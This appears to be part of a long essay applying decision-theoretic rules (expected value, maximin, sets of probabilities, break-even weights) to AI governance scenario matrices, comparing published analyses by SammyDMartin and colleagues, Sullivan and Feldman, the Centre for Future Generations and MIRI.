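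### Are probabilities there anyway?

Supporters of probabilities often reply to all of these objections that an analyst who leaves probabilities out still uses them without stating them. This is partly true. Analysts include a scenario only if they think it likely enough to be worth the time, and the IPCC must have made a similar judgment when it left out disasters.

But that judgment is rough, and people who make this reply often claim more. Including a cell implies only that its probability is above some low level, not that it is 0.25. An analyst who only reports where each goal fails relies on nothing more exact. An analyst who averages the scores gives every cell the same weight, and so does one who counts the cells where a goal passes, as the earlier objection to thresholds showed.

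Opponents of probabilities sometimes argue that scenarios need only pass the low level, because planners will then look for options that are acceptable in all of them. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program accepts this only where planners actually use the scenarios that way. In the AI table, no goal scores above 40 in every cell. If the planner needs a single goal to do better than that, somebody has to decide which failures matter most, and likelihood is an obvious consideration.

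The need for probabilities also depends on who will read the analysis. A minister who can question the scenario team may not need them in writing, but they are more useful to people who download the report, who can't question the team and usually know less than it does. The programme concluded that the case for probabilities is strongest when scenarios describe one or very few quantities, and weakest when they are complicated stories. By this standard, a planner has a better case for assigning probabilities to timelines than to alignment difficulty.

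### How good have AI forecasts been?

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress forecasts with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

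The table below compares the results with some of these forecasts and with others that Lifland and Kokotajlo report. FrontierMath tests difficult mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro and SWE-bench Verified test programming. The time horizon is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
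| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
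| SWE-bench Verified | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Survey of forecasters: 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% |

The errors didn't all go the same way. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI 2027*, found in February 2026 that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as the story described. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%. But revenue has grown faster than in the story, which had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. Todd also thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

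The misses aren't independent. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the slower one, and the faster one continued. A single wrong assumption can cause errors in forecasts on several benchmarks, so the table is weaker evidence than seven independent misses would be.

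Most of these forecasts are also single figures, so they don't show how good people's probabilities were. Todd did give a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2027, and AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although confirming the result could take several years. Events with a 7% chance sometimes happen, so one such miss proves little, though Todd calls his estimate woefully off. Of five formal forecasts that he scored, three results fell within his range and two were far above it. Checking probabilities properly would take many more forecasts, on questions that don't all depend on the same trend.

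### Weights on timelines

A planner who set the weights in early 2025 should probably move some weight towards short timelines, and should be less confident in any narrow range of dates. How much weight to move depends on whether the planner defines "short timelines" by what AI can do or by what it has changed in the economy. Recent results count for more under the first definition, because progress on mathematics and programming was much faster than most people expected. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

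Correcting the weights can change the choice. Suppose the planner gives harder alignment a probability of 0.5 and treats it as independent of timelines. If the probability of short timelines is also 0.5, the scenarios have equal weights and licensing wins. If the probability of short timelines is 0.7, security wins, as in the earlier example of independent forecasts. If it is 0.9, halt leads security by less than two points.

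Adding a fixed correction to every forecast would be a mistake, though. The forecasters who underestimated AI in mathematics were different from those who overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, and people learn from their errors. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. A planner who adjusts a recent forecast by the size of the errors from early 2025 may be correcting the same errors twice.

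### Weights on alignment difficulty

None of the results above measures alignment difficulty. Anyone can check a test score on a given date, but there is no set date when people can check whether present methods are enough to align AI far more capable than today's. People may discover that the methods are inadequate only after a serious failure. If nothing goes wrong, the reason could be that the problem was easy or that the most capable systems haven't been in a position to cause much harm.

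Forecasters could take on narrower questions, such as whether a training method that stops one kind of deception in today's models will still stop it in next year's. The answers would come soon enough to score their predictions, and a forecaster who was repeatedly wrong would deserve less trust. But a forecaster could do well on a hundred such questions and still be wrong about systems much more capable than any tested so far.

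The record of capability forecasts doesn't show in which direction forecasts of alignment difficulty are likely to be wrong. Forecasters can underestimate how fast AI improves at mathematics and either overestimate or underestimate how hard it is to control. If the chance of harder alignment stays at 0.5, raising the probability of short timelines from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the probability of short timelines with harder alignment from 0.25 to 0.35. Raising the chance of harder alignment as well needs a separate reason, such as evidence that developers would have too little time to improve their methods.

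In the example, with a 0.7 probability of short timelines and the two axes independent, security beats halt by 56.0 to 39.6 if the probability of harder alignment is 0.3. If that probability is 0.7, halt beats security by 61.0 to 48.6. Better timeline forecasts would help the planner decide whether to give up on licensing, but the choice between security and halt depends much more on the probability of harder alignment, which nobody has found a good way to check.

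## Ranges of probabilities and break-even weights

A planner who can't defend a single probability for short timelines with harder alignment may still be able to rule some out. She might find both one in a million and 99% absurd, even if she has no idea how to choose between 25% and 40%.

Decision theorists describe this state of mind with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Weights for the cells are *admissible* if the evidence doesn't rule them out. Suppose q, the probability of short timelines with harder alignment, can range from 0.2 to 0.5, and the other three cells split the remaining probability equally. Each goal then has a range of expected values.

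| Goal | Expected value at q = 0.2 | Expected value at q = 0.5 | Lowest | Best when q is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 55.6 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 0.30 to 0.34 |
| Halt | 46.7 | 59.2 | 46.7 | above 0.34 |
| Disclosure | 45.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 | never |
| Licensing | 59.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 | below 0.30 |

Expected value changes in a straight line as q changes, so each goal's lowest value is at one end of the range.

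### Choosing by the lowest expected value

A cautious planner can choose the goal whose lowest expected value across the admissible sets of weights is highest, which here is security. If only one set of weights is admissible, this is the ordinary expected value rule. If every set is admissible, a goal's lowest expected value is its score in its worst scenario, so the rule becomes maximin.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which preferences lead to this rule. They start from another of Ellsberg's experiments, which uses two urns of 100 balls each. The first urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the second holds black and red balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100. People don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. A set of probabilities can explain this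 preference, but a single probability can't, because black and red would both have to be less than 50% likely in the second urn. For example, if the chance of black in the second urn is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, so is the chance of red. A bet on either colour there then has a lowest expected value of $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

Gilboa and Schmeidler keep most of the usual axioms but weaken the independence axiom. The standard version requires a planner who prefers one goal to another to keep that preference when each is mixed, in the same proportions, with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same result in every cell.

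The example shows why. Halt ranks above licensing because its lowest expected value is higher, 46.7 to 42.5. Mixing each goal half and half with halt reverses the order, because halt stays at 46.7 while the mix of licensing and halt has a lowest expected value of 50.8. Licensing and halt do well under different weights, so each makes up for the other's weakness. Mixing both with a constant score couldn't reverse the order.

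They also assume that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. A planner who can divide effort between options therefore has a reason to hedge. Putting about 65% of effort into security and 35% into a halt gives an expected value of 52.5 whatever q is, and no other plan guarantees more across this range.

Splitting the remaining weight equally among the other three cells is also an assumption. If the planner allows any split, the lowest expected value falls to 32 for halt, 25 for licensing and 46.5 for security, so security still ranks first.

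### Keeping every goal that might be best

A less decisive rule, which Mogensen and Thorstad call Liberal, keeps every goal that has the highest expected value under at least one admissible set of weights. A related rule, Maximal, drops a goal only if a single rival has a higher expected value under every admissible set of weights. In the example, both rules keep licensing, security and halt, and both drop disclosure because security's expected value is at least 5.7 points higher throughout the range.

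The two rules can disagree about a compromise, such as a goal that scores 52 in every cell. Liberal rules it out because some other goal always has an expected value of at least 52.5. Maximal permits it because no single goal beats it throughout the range of q. Licensing and security fall below 52 when q is high, and halt falls below 52 when q is low. A planner who chooses the goal with the highest minimum expected value would pick the compromise, since its minimum is 52 and security's is 49.

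Neither rule tells a ministry which of the three remaining goals to fund. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, treat this kind of narrowing as a first stage. They call a choice objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the decision maker that it is wrong. The ministry can convince anyone who accepts the range and the scores that security is better than disclosure, because security has a higher expected value under every set of weights in the range. It can't make the same case for security over licensing, but it still has to choose a goal.

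They show that two conditions link this first stage to the lowest-expected-value rule. The first is that the planner never goes against a preference she could prove. The second, which they call caution, is that she takes a certain result over an uncertain one unless she can prove that the uncertain one is at least as good. Caution is much more demanding. For example, a cautious planner chooses a goal that scores 50 in every cell over security. Security has the higher expected value unless q is above about 0.45, but its expected value falls to 49 at the top of the range. She therefore gives up as much as 5.6 points of expected value to avoid a possible loss of one point.

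### Asking how likely a cell has to be

In break-even analysis, the planner finds the value of q at which the choice of goal would change, instead of estimating q first and then finding the best goal. The planner then asks whether the real probability is above or below that value. The crossover points of 0.30 and 0.34 are break-even weights.

For two goals, the calculation needs only two gaps. Licensing leads halt by an average of 31.7 points in the three other cells, and halt leads licensing by 65 points under short timelines with harder alignment. They tie when

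q / (1 − q) = 31.7 / 65,

which means odds of about 1 to 2, or a q of about 0.33. The planner can therefore ask a minister whether this cell is at least half as likely as the other three together. That is easier to discuss than a probability to two decimal places.

With two unknown probabilities, the break-even point becomes a line. Assuming timelines and alignment difficulty are independent, halt overtakes security when the probability of harder alignment reaches about 0.53 if the probability of short timelines is 0.7, or about 0.48 if it is 0.9. A planner choosing between these two goals can therefore leave much of the argument about timelines unsettled and focus on whether harder alignment is more likely than not. A 30% probability of harder alignment clearly favors security and an 80% probability clearly favors halt, but neither goal is a clear choice when the probability is about even.

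Break-even weights are only as reliable as the scores. If halt should score 60 instead of 80 under short timelines with harder alignment, its break-even weight with licensing rises from 0.33 to 0.41. Calculating break-even weights is a form of sensitivity analysis, which Cai describes as the most common way to deal with deep uncertainty in models of climate and the economy, though it doesn't give policymakers a unique answer.

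### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

Robust Decision Making brings in probabilities after the analysts have found the conditions under which each option does well. Robalino and Lempert (2000) did this in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, their study of carbon taxes and subsidies for low-emission technology.

In standard economic theory, a tax alone is more efficient unless markets fail. But early buyers of a new technology may lower its price for everyone or show others how well it works. A subsidy can then be worth more to society than it costs.

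In their model, the tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and normally rose by 5% a year. The subsidy started at 40% of the technology's cost and ended when low-emission technologies had half of the market, or if they still had less than a fifth after 15 years. The researchers judged each policy by the present value of economic output from 1995 to 2045.

The tax alone did best in the "classical limit", where learning, gains from scale and differences in preferences are all small. Outside that limit, the combined policy also made output less variable, because more early buyers gave everyone else better information.

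The choice therefore depended on how likely the classical case was, which nobody knew. Robalino and Lempert "proceed backwards" by asking what likelihoods would make a decision maker prefer one policy to the other. They used six levels of how classical the economy was and three levels of climate damage. They gave the most classical level a weight between 0 and 1 and divided the remaining weight equally among the other five. They did the same for the lowest level of damage and the other two, then mapped which policy had the higher expected output for each pair of weights.

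They found that policymakers would prefer the combined policy if they saw at least about a one-in-three chance that the wider benefits of early adoption were important. Someone who thought these benefits were probably unimportant could therefore still support subsidies. Two people with quite different estimates could agree on the policy as long as both estimates were above a third.

Robalino and Lempert then compared the conditions with evidence. If users varied and were averse to risk, the subsidy paid off even when cost reductions from larger production were only a sixth as strong as those estimated for natural gas turbines. But they had no real data on how quickly people learn from one another's purchases, and they called their models and data "very crude". A planner judging the probability of "harder alignment" has the same difficulty, because it is hard to tell whether something has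 a one-in-three chance if nobody can observe it directly.

The break-even figure also depends on the researchers' choice to divide the remaining probability equally among the other levels. A different division could change the figure, as it does in the AI example when q's weight comes from a single cell.

The researchers searched about 5,000 combinations of inputs for exceptions. The tax alone also did better where users learned nothing from one another, where they learned little and had identical preferences, or where energy costs had no effect on growth. The search gives some support to the general result, but it didn't test the 1-to-2 odds themselves.

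### Too much power for extreme weights

Mogensen and Thorstad object that the usual rules for sets of probabilities give individual probability assignments too much influence. They compare the set to a committee in which each member holds one admissible assignment. Under Liberal, a goal stays on the list if even one member ranks it first, however badly it does on the other members' assignments. Maximal keeps every goal that Liberal keeps, and may keep others.

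Mogensen and Thorstad think that both rules would probably permit all three of Robalino and Lempert's policies: the tax, the subsidy and the combination. They probably overstate the problem, because Robalino and Lempert found no cases where subsidies alone were a viable response to climate change. Liberal would then rule out the subsidy alone, but it would not settle the main question of whether to add subsidies to a tax.

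A rule that permitted only goals that are best under *every* admissible set of weights would instead be too strict. Any member could then veto any goal, and in the AI example the rule would permit none.

The lowest-expected-value rule gives an answer, but it judges each goal only by the probabilities in the range that are worst for that goal. Suppose again that q is between 0.2 and 0.5 and the remaining probability can be divided among the other cells in any way. A planner is comparing two improved versions of security. Version A scores one point more than the original under short timelines with harder alignment, and version B scores 20 points more than the original under long timelines with easier alignment. A ranks higher because its lowest expected value is 47.0 and B's is 46.5, although A's expected value is never more than half a point above B's and can be almost 16 points below it.

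A Hurwicz-style rule, which weighs the highest expected value as well as the lowest, doesn't remove the objection, because the result still ignores every member between the most optimistic and the most pessimistic. In the original example, with the other cells splitting the remaining probability equally, halt wins under this rule unless the lowest expected value gets more than about 60% of the weight.

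Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that judging an option by its worst expected value is unreasonable. They point out that the set of probabilities used for the final choice can be smaller than the set used to decide what is provable. For example, a planner could rule out disclosure using the full range of 0.2 to 0.5, then choose among the remaining options using 0.25 to 0.45. This reduces the influence of the most extreme weights, but the ends of the smaller range now have the influence that the ends of the full range had. With these numbers, security still scores highest, at 50.1 compared with 48.8 for halt.

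Defenders of Liberal and Maximal can answer that the evidence sometimes justifies a long list. If it doesn't settle whether licensing is better than a halt, the planner doesn't know enough to rank them. This defense is convincing when the planner's job is to report what the evidence supports, but less so when the planner has to spend the money by March.

The critics' claim that most of the committee disagrees with the choice depends on how its members are counted. In the example, security is best on only 12% of the range from 0.2 to 0.5, licensing on 34% and halt on 53%, which seems to show that choosing security gives too much power to a minority. But counting by length treats every value of q in the range as equally likely, and a planner who accepts that should just use the average, 0.35, which favours halt by about half a point.

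The shares also depend on how the planner measures the range. Using odds instead of probabilities raises halt's share from 53% to about 65%, even though nobody's opinion has changed. The reply that the members aren't rival candidates for one correct answer doesn't settle which measure she should use.

Another argument for security doesn't depend on counting. Across the range, its expected value is never more than 10.2 points below the best goal's, while the largest shortfall is 12.3 points for halt, 15.8 for disclosure and 16.7 for licensing. A planner who dislikes judging goals by their worst expected value could therefore still choose security, although the ends of the range again determine the result.

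### Who sets the range?

Changing the range can change the winner, just as changing a single probability can.

| Range of q | Highest lowest expected value | Kept by Liberal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.30 | Licensing | Licensing |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | Security | Licensing, security, halt |
| 0.20 to 0.65 | Halt | Licensing, security, halt |
| 0.35 to 0.60 | Halt | Halt |

If the bottom of the range stays at 0.2, security wins as long as the top is between about 0.30 and 0.61. This makes the argument lopsided, because supporters of halt only have to persuade the planner that a probability above 0.61 is possible, while supporters of licensing have to persuade her to rule out every probability above 0.30.

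If a ministry tries to avoid the argument by using the lowest and highest answers from a group of forecasters, one forecaster can decide the policy. For example, if the answers run from 0.2 to 0.5 and one more forecaster says 0.65, the choice switches from security to halt. This is a literal case of Mogensen and Thorstad's objection. Leaving out the highest and lowest answers would help, but somebody has to decide how many to leave out, preferably before seeing them.

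Evidence alone can't settle this decision. Gilboa and colleagues say that what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective, and compare this judgment to a statistician's choice of significance level, the standard for how surprising a result must be before it counts against a hypothesis. Statisticians can agree on a level in advance and use it for many studies, but governments have no such convention for how implausible a view about AI alignment must be before they may ignore it.

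Using a range does shift the dispute, but it can also narrow it. Suppose one official puts q at 0.25 and another at 0.4. Under expected value, the first chooses licensing and the second chooses halt. If each accepts the other's estimate as admissible and would rather be safe than rely on their own, they can settle on security. Its expected value is 1.75 points below licensing's by the first official's estimate, and 3.8 points below halt's by the second's.

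People can drop disclosure without agreeing on a range, because only someone who puts q above about 0.83 could prefer disclosure to security.

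## How published AI scenario matrices pick their winners

All the rules so far need a score, or at least a grade, for each goal in each scenario. Published AI matrices mostly omit these. They give the best strategy or advice for each scenario, then an overall recommendation, and may not state the rule behind it. No published AI matrix appears to give every policy a numerical score in every scenario, or to compare several decision rules on the same scores.

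### Three strategies on a heat map

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) is the published analysis most like the four-goal example. It compares three strategies on the same two axes, timelines and alignment difficulty. Under Cooperative Development, national and international rules help careful developers stay ahead and use their AI to defend against dangerous AI. Under Strategic Advantage, the US or a small group of allies takes control of its AI companies and tries to win the AI race. Under a Global Moratorium, countries jointly stop development above a certain level of capability.

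Timelines are measured to the arrival of AI that can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. They count as short below five years, medium from five to 20, and long above 20. Alignment difficulty runs from 1 to 10, and present techniques are enough at levels 1 to 3. Levels 4 to 7 need techniques that are still experimental, and levels 8 to 10 need fundamentally new ones, if alignment is possible at all.

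The result is a heat map of the preferred strategy. Cooperative Development is best if timelines are long enough, however hard alignment is, and also does well on shorter timelines if alignment is easy. Strategic Advantage is best on fairly short timelines with easy or moderate alignment. A moratorium is best if alignment is very hard, unless timelines are long. It is also best on extremely short timelines, even if alignment is easier.

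### What a map of winners leaves out

If we turn the four-goal table into a map like this, security gets the first cell, halt the second, and licensing the last two. From the map alone, a planner can count each goal's cells or add up those cells' probabilities, but she can't work out an expected value, a lowest score or a regret, because these depend on the scores, which the map leaves out.

Very different tables can produce the same map of winners. Suppose security scored 90 instead of 65 under long timelines with easier alignment, and 41 instead of 38 under short timelines with harder alignment. Every cell would keep its winner, but security would overtake licensing under equal weighting, 61.5 to 56.25, and overtake disclosure under maximin, 41 to 40. If instead the only change were that halt scored 41 rather than 80 in its best cell, the map would again stay the same, but licensing would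 replace security as the minimax regret choice.

Counting cells is also a poor rule because it is vulnerable to the vote-splitting described earlier and, on a map with a continuous time axis, the result depends on the axis's scale. On a map from three to 30 years, timelines above 20 years fill 37% of the space if every year has the same width, but about 18% on a logarithmic scale.

SammyDMartin and colleagues offer their map as advice for people who already have a view about timelines and difficulty, and they don't choose a winner by counting cells. They argue separately for Cooperative Development as the default, "assuming it can work", because they think it has the fewest built-in risks and is the easiest strategy to leave if it turns out to be wrong. Their rule for a planner who doesn't know which cell applies is roughly to choose the strategy that keeps the most options open.

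To draw the map, SammyDMartin and colleagues also assume that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between the three strategies. They call this unrealistic, but it lets them show the effect of timelines and alignment difficulty separately from everything else. Someone who thinks Strategic Advantage would lead to a world war should still dislike it less when timelines are short and alignment is easy.

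So the map shows which way a preference should move, but a reader who starts with a strong preference could end up with quite different winners. Adding points to a whole row, unlike adding them to a whole column, can change which policy wins a cell. If a general drawback lowered licensing's score by 20 points in every cell, licensing would lose its last cell to halt, 60 to 70.

The map also leaves out feasibility. The analysis ranks Cooperative Development as the easiest strategy to get governments to adopt and a moratorium as the hardest, but the map assumes that all three strategies are feasible in principle. It therefore compares the value of each strategy once adopted, but someone deciding what to campaign for needs the expected value of trying. The strategies can also be hard to tell apart in practice. The analysis counts SB 1047, a failed Californian AI safety bill, as Cooperative Development,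 but notes that it would have worked as a moratorium if developers couldn't show that their models were safe.

The planner also has some control over the timeline axis. Strategic Advantage would speed up AI development, which is one of the analysis's reasons against adopting it when timelines are long. A moratorium would slow development. As in the four-goal table, the cells have to exclude the effects of the strategies being compared.

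Scoring the map properly would also require deciding how to compare different bad outcomes. SammyDMartin and colleagues rank their aims: first avoiding extinction and futures with more suffering than flourishing, then avoiding authoritarian futures that fall far short of what is possible, then avoiding any unnecessary lock-in of values. If the order were strict, a strategy that made extinction a millionth less likely would win however authoritarian it was, and no single scale from 0 to 100 could represent that. They call the list a set of heuristics and want to trade the risks off against each other, so they presumably don't mean the order strictly. Trading the risks off requires deciding how much extra risk of lasting authoritarianism to accept for a given cut in the risk of extinction.

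### A modest chance of hard alignment

A reader commenting on the analysis objected that Cooperative Development is best only if alignment is almost certain to be easy. The reader argued that misalignment would be so much worse than delay that even a modest chance of hard alignment favours a moratorium, unless the moratorium might permanently prevent people from building friendly AI.

This is an expected value argument, and it depends on how much better one strategy is than the other in each scenario, which the map leaves out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moratorium does 100 points more good than Cooperative Development if alignment is hard, and 10 points less if it is easy. A map would show each strategy winning one cell, but the moratorium has the higher expected value whenever the chance of hard alignment is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

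One of the writers replied that the map shows the best strategy for someone *certain* of the timeline and the difficulty of alignment. With full probability distributions, a moratorium would probably do better than the map suggests, especially for people who take short timelines or hard alignment seriously. But the writer added that a half-successful moratorium is the worst outcome if alignment is feasible, because the careful developers lose their lead and somebody else builds dangerous AI before anyone has a defence against it.

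That possibility can change the result a lot. Suppose that when alignment is hard, an attempted moratorium has a one-in-four chance of working and gaining the 100 points. Otherwise it half-works and leaves the world 20 points worse off than Cooperative Development would. The expected gain is then 25 − 15 = 10 points, and the break-even chance of hard alignment rises from 9% to 50%. This calculation leaves out any extra harm that a half-successful moratorium would do if alignment were easy.

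Other commenters disagreed about how likely a moratorium is to work. One thought it would require a totalitarian world government that policed personal computers, and that stopping only the large training runs would cause a minor delay at best. Another thought computing power would be harder to control than pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people use to make methamphetamine, but that similar methods would work. People with these two views could accept every colour on the heat map and still recommend opposite strategies.

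### The timeline bands two years later

The analysis appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, on 11 December 2024. Its short-timeline band covered the five years to December 2029, two of which have passed. The map's example of an extremely short timeline was 2027, which is next year.

If a planner keeps the timeline bands but counts from today, some fixed forecasts will now fall in a different band. Someone who expected AI to replace remote workers by mid-2031 had a medium timeline when the analysis came out and has a short one now. For moderately difficult alignment, the analysis recommends a sophisticated form of Cooperative Development on medium timelines, but Strategic Advantage or a moratorium on short ones, so this person's preferred strategy should have changed even if the forecast hasn't.

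The long-timeline band may also deserve less weight than it did, though AI forecasts from that period missed in both directions. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that if AI keeps improving predictably with scale, as many leaders of AI companies expect, superintelligence could be three to five years away. Superintelligence is a much higher bar than AI that can replace a remote worker. Cooperative Development wins every cell with a long enough timeline, so it loses the most if those cells become less likely.

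### Eight worlds and a base case

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who previously built AI systems for the US government, chose different axes. Their essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, asks whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", whether it will be easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier. "Bounded and jagged" AI is very good at some things and poor at others, and its progress eventually stalls.

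| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main advice for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten export controls; manage risks with China |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and pace development for safety |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and build resilience |
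| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences, or consider holding back |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Keep up research and get AI into wide use |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Focus on safety and shared prosperity |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems first, perhaps by opening them up |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

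Sullivan and Feldman's matrix has no axis for alignment difficulty, though they discuss loss of control in the superintelligence worlds. They suggest that a later version could distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence once it is clear that superintelligence is within reach. Anyone who thinks alignment difficulty matters most would want that axis now, because it could determine whether winning the race in World One is good or disastrous.

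Sullivan and Feldman say that six priorities hold across most of the worlds: computing power, robotics and advanced manufacturing, a strong scientific and industrial base, risk management, the spread of American AI abroad, and alliances. This is a threshold rule, under which a priority passes if it is useful enough in most worlds. But they don't say how useful is enough, and when the options are as broad as "computing power" and "alliances", almost anything sensible will pass. They accept that the relative importance of these priorities varies from world to world, and a government with a limited budget has to decide which matter most.

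More specific policies do worse on the same test. Export controls on chips are a central policy in World One and remain valuable in World Five. In World Three, they are essentially useless if China develops its own alternative to American chips, and in World Seven they might hold back the spread of American systems.

To choose policy across the worlds, Sullivan and Feldman recommend that policymakers start from a base case, the world they think most likely, and test each major proposal against it. Next they should look for ways to avoid or soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even if those worlds are less likely. Then they should hedge by identifying which policies succeed in several worlds, which are reversible, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for movement along the three axes and update the odds of each world.

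Starting from the most likely world is risky when there are many worlds, because even the most likely one may be improbable. With eight worlds, it could have a probability of 13%. This approach can mislead even with four. Suppose short timelines with harder alignment have a probability of 0.28 and each of the other three worlds has 0.24. Planning for the most likely world then leads to choosing halt, which ranks third on expected value, at 50.0, behind licensing at 54.6 and security at 53.8.

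The later steps could correct this, but the essay doesn't specify how much performance in the base case a government should give up for protection in other scenarios. As that amount grows, the method moves from planning for a single future towards maximin, so two officials could follow every step and still disagree about whether to start a Manhattan Project.

In the PBS interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), Sullivan said that the heads of some major American AI labs believe we are living in World One. He also called it "totally credible" that catching up is easy, since Chinese companies have quickly produced models close in capability to American ones. He wanted the US to "lay chips on both bets" about whether large language models are enough or AI also needs models of the physical world. Minimax regret favours this kind of mixed plan more readily than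 expected value does.

The third axis also depends on what the US does. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would probably start racing overnight if the US reached superintelligence, so American success in World Two could turn it into World One. They acknowledge that policy can shift the odds at the margins. But if a planner scores a big push for superintelligence in World Two without including China's response, the push will look safer than it is.

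### Scenarios without a winner

Some AI scenario sets don't rank policies. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings, so that policymakers can stress-test their plans. Readers supply the plans and the scoring.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its scenario set by starting with 25 factors and cutting them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research and whether a binding international safety agreement exists. These questions give 512 combinations. Staff used their own judgment to discard the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these with outside experts. They considered giving the scenarios likelihoods but decided against it because they wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions that could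 lead to it.

Among the combinations CFG discarded was one in which anyone can download powerful open-weight models but large-scale misuse doesn't follow. CFG says it left this out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and the set had to stay small. That is a reasonable way to choose scenarios for a workshop. But if a planner counts the scenarios in which a ban on open-weight models does well, the count will be biased toward the ban, because the set excludes futures in which it would have done needless harm.

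CFG also discarded a scenario in which the US and China are in an AI arms race but AI can't automate AI research, which it judged unrealistic. Sullivan and Feldman include something similar in two of their eight worlds, where China races to the frontier but AI stays bounded. The definitions aren't identical, since CFG's arms race requires huge government projects on both sides. Still, a policy designed for a long contest over useful but limited AI could pass in a quarter of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds and fit almost none of CFG's scenarios.

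### One acceptable trajectory

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. In the first, countries build the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI development (an "off switch") and eventually use it. In the second, the US government races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide. The third continues today's light regulation. In the fourth, countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage rival projects. The team rates each response on four risks.

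| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The team concludes that every trajectory except the first appears to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. This applies a threshold to whole strategies instead of individual cells. The columns are kinds of harm that could all happen in the same future, so they can't be used to count the scenarios in which each strategy is acceptable. The team doesn't say where the threshold lies, but the ratings fit a rule that no risk may be high, since only the first trajectory meets it.

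The choice of threshold hardly matters here, though, because the first trajectory dominates the other three. It rates at least as well as each of them in every column and better in at least two. Expected value, maximin and minimax regret would all allow choosing it, and no plausible weights on the four risks would put another trajectory ahead. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to dispute the ratings or the list of columns.

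Both are open to dispute. The team lists slow AI benefits and difficulty of implementation as drawbacks of a halt, but doesn't give either a column, and adding one would probably end the halt's dominance. The ratings also assume a world that has already managed to coordinate, so they leave out the danger of a half-successful moratorium. The team regards loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, so in the terms of the four-goal table it is mainly scoring short timelines with harder alignment, where SammyDMartin and colleagues would also favour a moratorium.

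*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that even people who doubt that alignment is hard should want an off switch, because it would also help against terrorism and international instability. A government could accept this argument without deciding which cell of the matrix it is in, as long as building the off switch doesn't cost too much or commit anyone to a halt.

### Scoring the ability to change course

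The scores in the four-goal table are for a planner who picks one goal and sticks to it. But a ministry can start with one policy and switch to another when it learns more. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta built their 1972 measure of robustness on this idea. It is the share of good final outcomes that remain within reach after the first step of a plan.

By this measure, Cooperative Development does very well. SammyDMartin and colleagues think it can turn into either of the other strategies, and that moving to a moratorium would mostly mean tightening controls step by step. Strategic Advantage is very hard to leave, because arms races are hard to calm down. A moratorium could give way to Cooperative Development, though lifting it might bring a sudden jump in AI capability if chips had kept improving. They think a move from a moratorium to Strategic Advantage is infeasible. If we count each strategy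 itself as a possible end point and treat the very hard moves as closed, Cooperative Development keeps all three end points open, a moratorium two and Strategic Advantage one.

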